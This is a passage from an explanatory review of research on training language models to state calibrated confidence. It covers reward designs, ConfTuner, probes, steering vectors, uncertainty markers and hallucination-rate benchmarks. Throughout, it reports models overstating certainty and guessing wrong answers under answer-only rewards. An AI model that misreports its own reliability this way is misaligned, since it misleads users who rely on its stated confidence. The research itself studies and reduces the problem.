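Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often didn't have enough information. It had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence as a number. They compared it with a model whose only reward was a point for each right answer, and tested both models on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

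| Model and confidence measure | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests: ECE | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, answer's probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
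| Combined reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got the results one would expect if it claimed to be certain every time. It was right 63% of the time, its average gap was the remaining 37 points, and its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. On the other tests, this training made calibration worse than in the original model, which supports Kalai and colleagues' argument.

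The combined reward reduced the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of this improvement comes from lowering the model's average confidence. A model that stated 62% for every answer would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model's was 0.21, so its confidence did help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but only moderately. The probability of the answer's words ranked the other model's HotpotQA answers slightly better, at 0.72.

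On the other tests, stated confidence was the best of these measures, although its ECE of 0.21 was still high. The trained model also sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers from separate attempts. In a separate training run, the combined reward cut the ECE on mathematics problems from 0.26 to 0.10. However, a separate classifier matched this ECE and ranked the answers better (0.78 compared with 0.67).

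The reward mattered much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained on the combined reward to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09, still far below 0.34.

### Scoring every possible confidence at once

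Reinforcement learning scores the one number that the model happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead adjusted the probabilities of all the numbers it might have written. After the model has answered, their method takes the probability qᵢ that it will write each percentage i from 0 to 100. The *tokenized Brier score* is the average penalty over these possibilities:

loss = Σ qᵢ (correct − i/100)²

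Suppose a model has given a wrong answer and would state 0% with probability 0.1, 50% with probability 0.2, and 100% with probability 0.7. Its loss is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.75. Training reduces the loss by moving probability from 100% towards the lower percentages. If the answer had been right, training would move probability towards the higher ones. Over many similar questions, the loss is lowest when the model always states the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. Nobody has to supply a target confidence, because the loss depends only on the model's stated percentages and whether each answer was right.

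Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on five sets of questions, including trivia and school mathematics. The table gives the ECE before and after training.

| Model | HotpotQA: before | HotpotQA: after | Average of five: before | Average of five: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.188 |
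| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.287 |

The method worked well for Llama and Ministral but much less well for Qwen, which remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on. On school mathematics, Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, from 0.131 before training to 0.130 after. A proper scoring rule determines which report is best, but it doesn't ensure that training will produce that report.

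### When models never try low confidence

One obstacle is that many models almost never state low confidence before this training begins. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. When they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve. The model had shifted between a few high confidence values without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

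The mathematics of the training explains why this can happen. The pressure on the model's score for a given confidence value is

π × (u − J)

where π is the probability of stating that value, u is its expected reward, and J is the average reward over all values. A value that the model rarely states has a small π, so training barely strengthens it even if it would earn much more. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the model can state either 95% or 20%. If it states 20% only once in a hundred times, the pressure towards that better report is about 25 times weaker than if it stated each value half the time. The same formula applies to ConfTuner's loss, and a strong initial preference for high numbers may be one reason why Qwen improved so little.

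Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each answer's confidence target was halfway between its own score and the average score for the question. If 20 of the 50 were right (an average of 0.4), a right answer got a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The researchers used equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model practised the whole range. The model learned to state low confidence after wrong answers, but training didn't reward it for imitating the reasoning that led to them. This stage improved both calibration and ranking in five versions of reinforcement learning, while accuracy stayed similar.

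A smaller experiment failed for a related reason. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often it would answer a question correctly, after publicly registering the plan and the criteria for success. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target confidence was 95% for questions it always got right and 5% for questions it never got right.

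The plan kept only the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. But this removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the model learned to say it was 95% sure almost regardless of the question. The experiment failed by its registered criteria. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

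Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, an exploratory step outside the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave 0.501, so the model hadn't just learned a format. The model trained on the unshuffled targets used two numbers almost exclusively: 5% for about half its answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for the other half, of which 77.1% were right. Both numbers were about 18 points too extreme. Accuracy still fell to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence.

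The best probe on the original model, at a middle layer and the last token of the answer, had an AUROC of 0.837. The trained model could therefore express much of the information available to the probe, but not all of it, and only by choosing between two numbers. On MMLU, which tests many other subjects, the trained model's AUROC was just 0.616.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

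A model's confidence might be accurate on new questions because the model detects its own errors, or because it has learned that it is usually right about arithmetic and often wrong about medicine. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* describes an attempt to distinguish these possibilities in ten open models. The researchers trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the right option. They added a small set of trainable weights and read the prediction with a linear probe, so the models did not state their confidence in text.

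Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73 on topics that the researchers had kept out of training. They then compared accuracy with *consistency*, a measure of how concentrated the model's answers are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the M options. The measure is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. It does not depend on which option is right.

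In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 97% and Canberra, Melbourne and Perth 1% each. The entropy is 0.17 out of a maximum of 1.39 (ln 4), so the consistency is 0.88. The accuracy is only 0.01, because the correct answer is Canberra. Asked for the capital of France, the same model gives Paris 97% and three other cities 1% each. The consistency is again 0.88, but the accuracy is 0.97. A confidence signal that follows consistency would be equally high for Sydney and Paris.

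The trained models' confidence often matched the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy. On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On calculations similar to those in training, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

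When models trained on calculations were asked about science or medicine, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the datasets, confidence matched accuracy better on questions close to the training data and consistency better on distant ones. The researchers suggest that a model learns how often it is right on familiar kinds of questions, much as an outside observer could, whereas it can use consistency on any question.

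Consistency is still useful, because models usually answer consistently when they have learned the facts. But good calibration may then hide the errors a model repeats most consistently. Say a model gives 100 answers as consistently as it gave Sydney, and 80 of them are right. If consistency is its only guide, a Brier reward favours stating 80% for every answer. Its ECE would be zero, but its stated confidence would not distinguish the 20 wrong answers from the right ones. Cheang and colleagues found a similar limit in probes, which had trouble detecting errors that look like recall inside the model.

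The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether Damani and colleagues' model, which reasons before stating its confidence, relies on the same signal. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's confidence in right and wrong answers that it gives with equal consistency.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

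Training might also have to connect information that the original model keeps apart. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two linear probes to Qwen2.5-7B. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. They then measured the angle between the two lists of weights, w and v, by their cosine:

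cosine = (w·v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has accurate information about its chances of success but doesn't use that information when it states its confidence.

The angle alone is weak evidence for this. Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give related scores, because the values in a hidden state tend to be correlated. The probes also came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average hidden states, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26 with the confidence prompt, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. So the angle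 between the directions depends on the task.

Steering gives more direct evidence that a model's stated confidence can change independently of its chance of being right. Miao and Ungar asked the same questions under 11 instructions that called for different levels of confidence, and computed a steering vector from the high and low ratings. Adding this vector to Llama 3.1 8B raised its average stated confidence on trivia from 48% to 88%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. The model only rated its confidence and didn't answer the questions. Miao and Ungar then used an accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each rating, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. As in Yang and Jia's probe-guided steering, the trained probe supplied the judgement of accuracy.

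This separation fits Kumaran's finding that a model's rating predicts whether it will stand by an answer better than whether the answer is right.

How often a model overstates its certainty also depends on the form in which it reports it. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the pencil isn't in the white box, the model can't know whether it is in the blue one. In puzzles like this, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in ordinary sentences with words like "is" or "might". The rate was 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counted as certain.

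Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 features that make the model more likely to use words such as "might". Suppressing them removed every expression of uncertainty from answers that had been correctly cautious. Suppressing the corresponding features for certainty changed nothing, so certainty seems to be this model's default. When the researchers tripled the activity of the uncertainty features on the model's errors, 30 of 82 unjustified answers changed to "I don't know", but only one of 241 ratings of 5 went down. A model may therefore have a usable signal of uncertainty that affects its sentences but not its numerical ratings.

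### Training explicit reports of uncertainty

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues from Berkeley and Virginia Tech trained models to report uncertainty at two points. They first trained a model to state its confidence, q, after each answer. A right answer earned 2q − q² and a wrong one −q². This is Damani and colleagues' reward in another form, since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)².

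The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that Guo and colleagues classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. A model could achieve much of this improvement by stating 36% confidence after every answer, but its Brier score would be about 0.23. The trained model scored 0.166, so its confidence must also have separated many right answers from wrong ones.

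Guo and colleagues then examined the hidden state where the model writes its confidence. The original model stated high confidence for both right and wrong answers. After training, it stated low confidence for many wrong answers, though the hidden states as a whole remained similar to those of the original. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the model already had a weak confidence signal and that training made it better at expressing that signal in words. This is plausible and fits Miao and Ungar's account, but comparing hidden states before and after training doesn't show that the original signal was about correctness.

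The second kind of report comes during the reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a special marker whenever it was unsure of a fact, using these rewards:

| Final answer | Without the marker | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. The marker therefore raises the expected reward when p is below about 57%, assuming that writing it doesn't change the answer. This reward trains the model to give a yes-or-no warning instead of a probability.

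Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. In a separate test, a probe read the hidden states around the marker and decided whether the system should look up more information. The trained system flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers this way, compared with 128 of 848 for the original. About 83% of its warnings were about wrong answers. For comparison, about 71% of the trained model's answers on the six question sets were wrong, so flagging every answer there would have been right 71% of the time.

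Accuracy on the six sets also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this may have little to do with uncertainty. The original model gave a final answer in the required form in only 59% of its replies, and the trained model did so in almost 100%. If replies without such an answer counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 29% after.

### How often current models guess

The most widely used models are closed to this kind of analysis, but anyone can count how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The firm also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate:

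rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

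If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each answered 3,600 of the 6,000 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 1,416 false answers to the other 2,400, and Gemini 4 Argon about 96. This example assumes equal accuracy to illustrate the rates, and the models' real accuracies may differ.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model can recognise its errors, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. One Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The measure also counts a refusal as a success even when the model would have answered correctly.

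These figures describe the models' behaviour, not their internal signals. GPT-6.2 Astra might guess often because its hidden states don't mark those answers as doubtful, or because its training rewards answering even when they do. Gemini 4 Argon might have a more accurate signal, or might answer only at a higher level of confidence. Outside researchers can't use probes to decide between these explanations, because neither OpenAI nor Google has released its model's weights.
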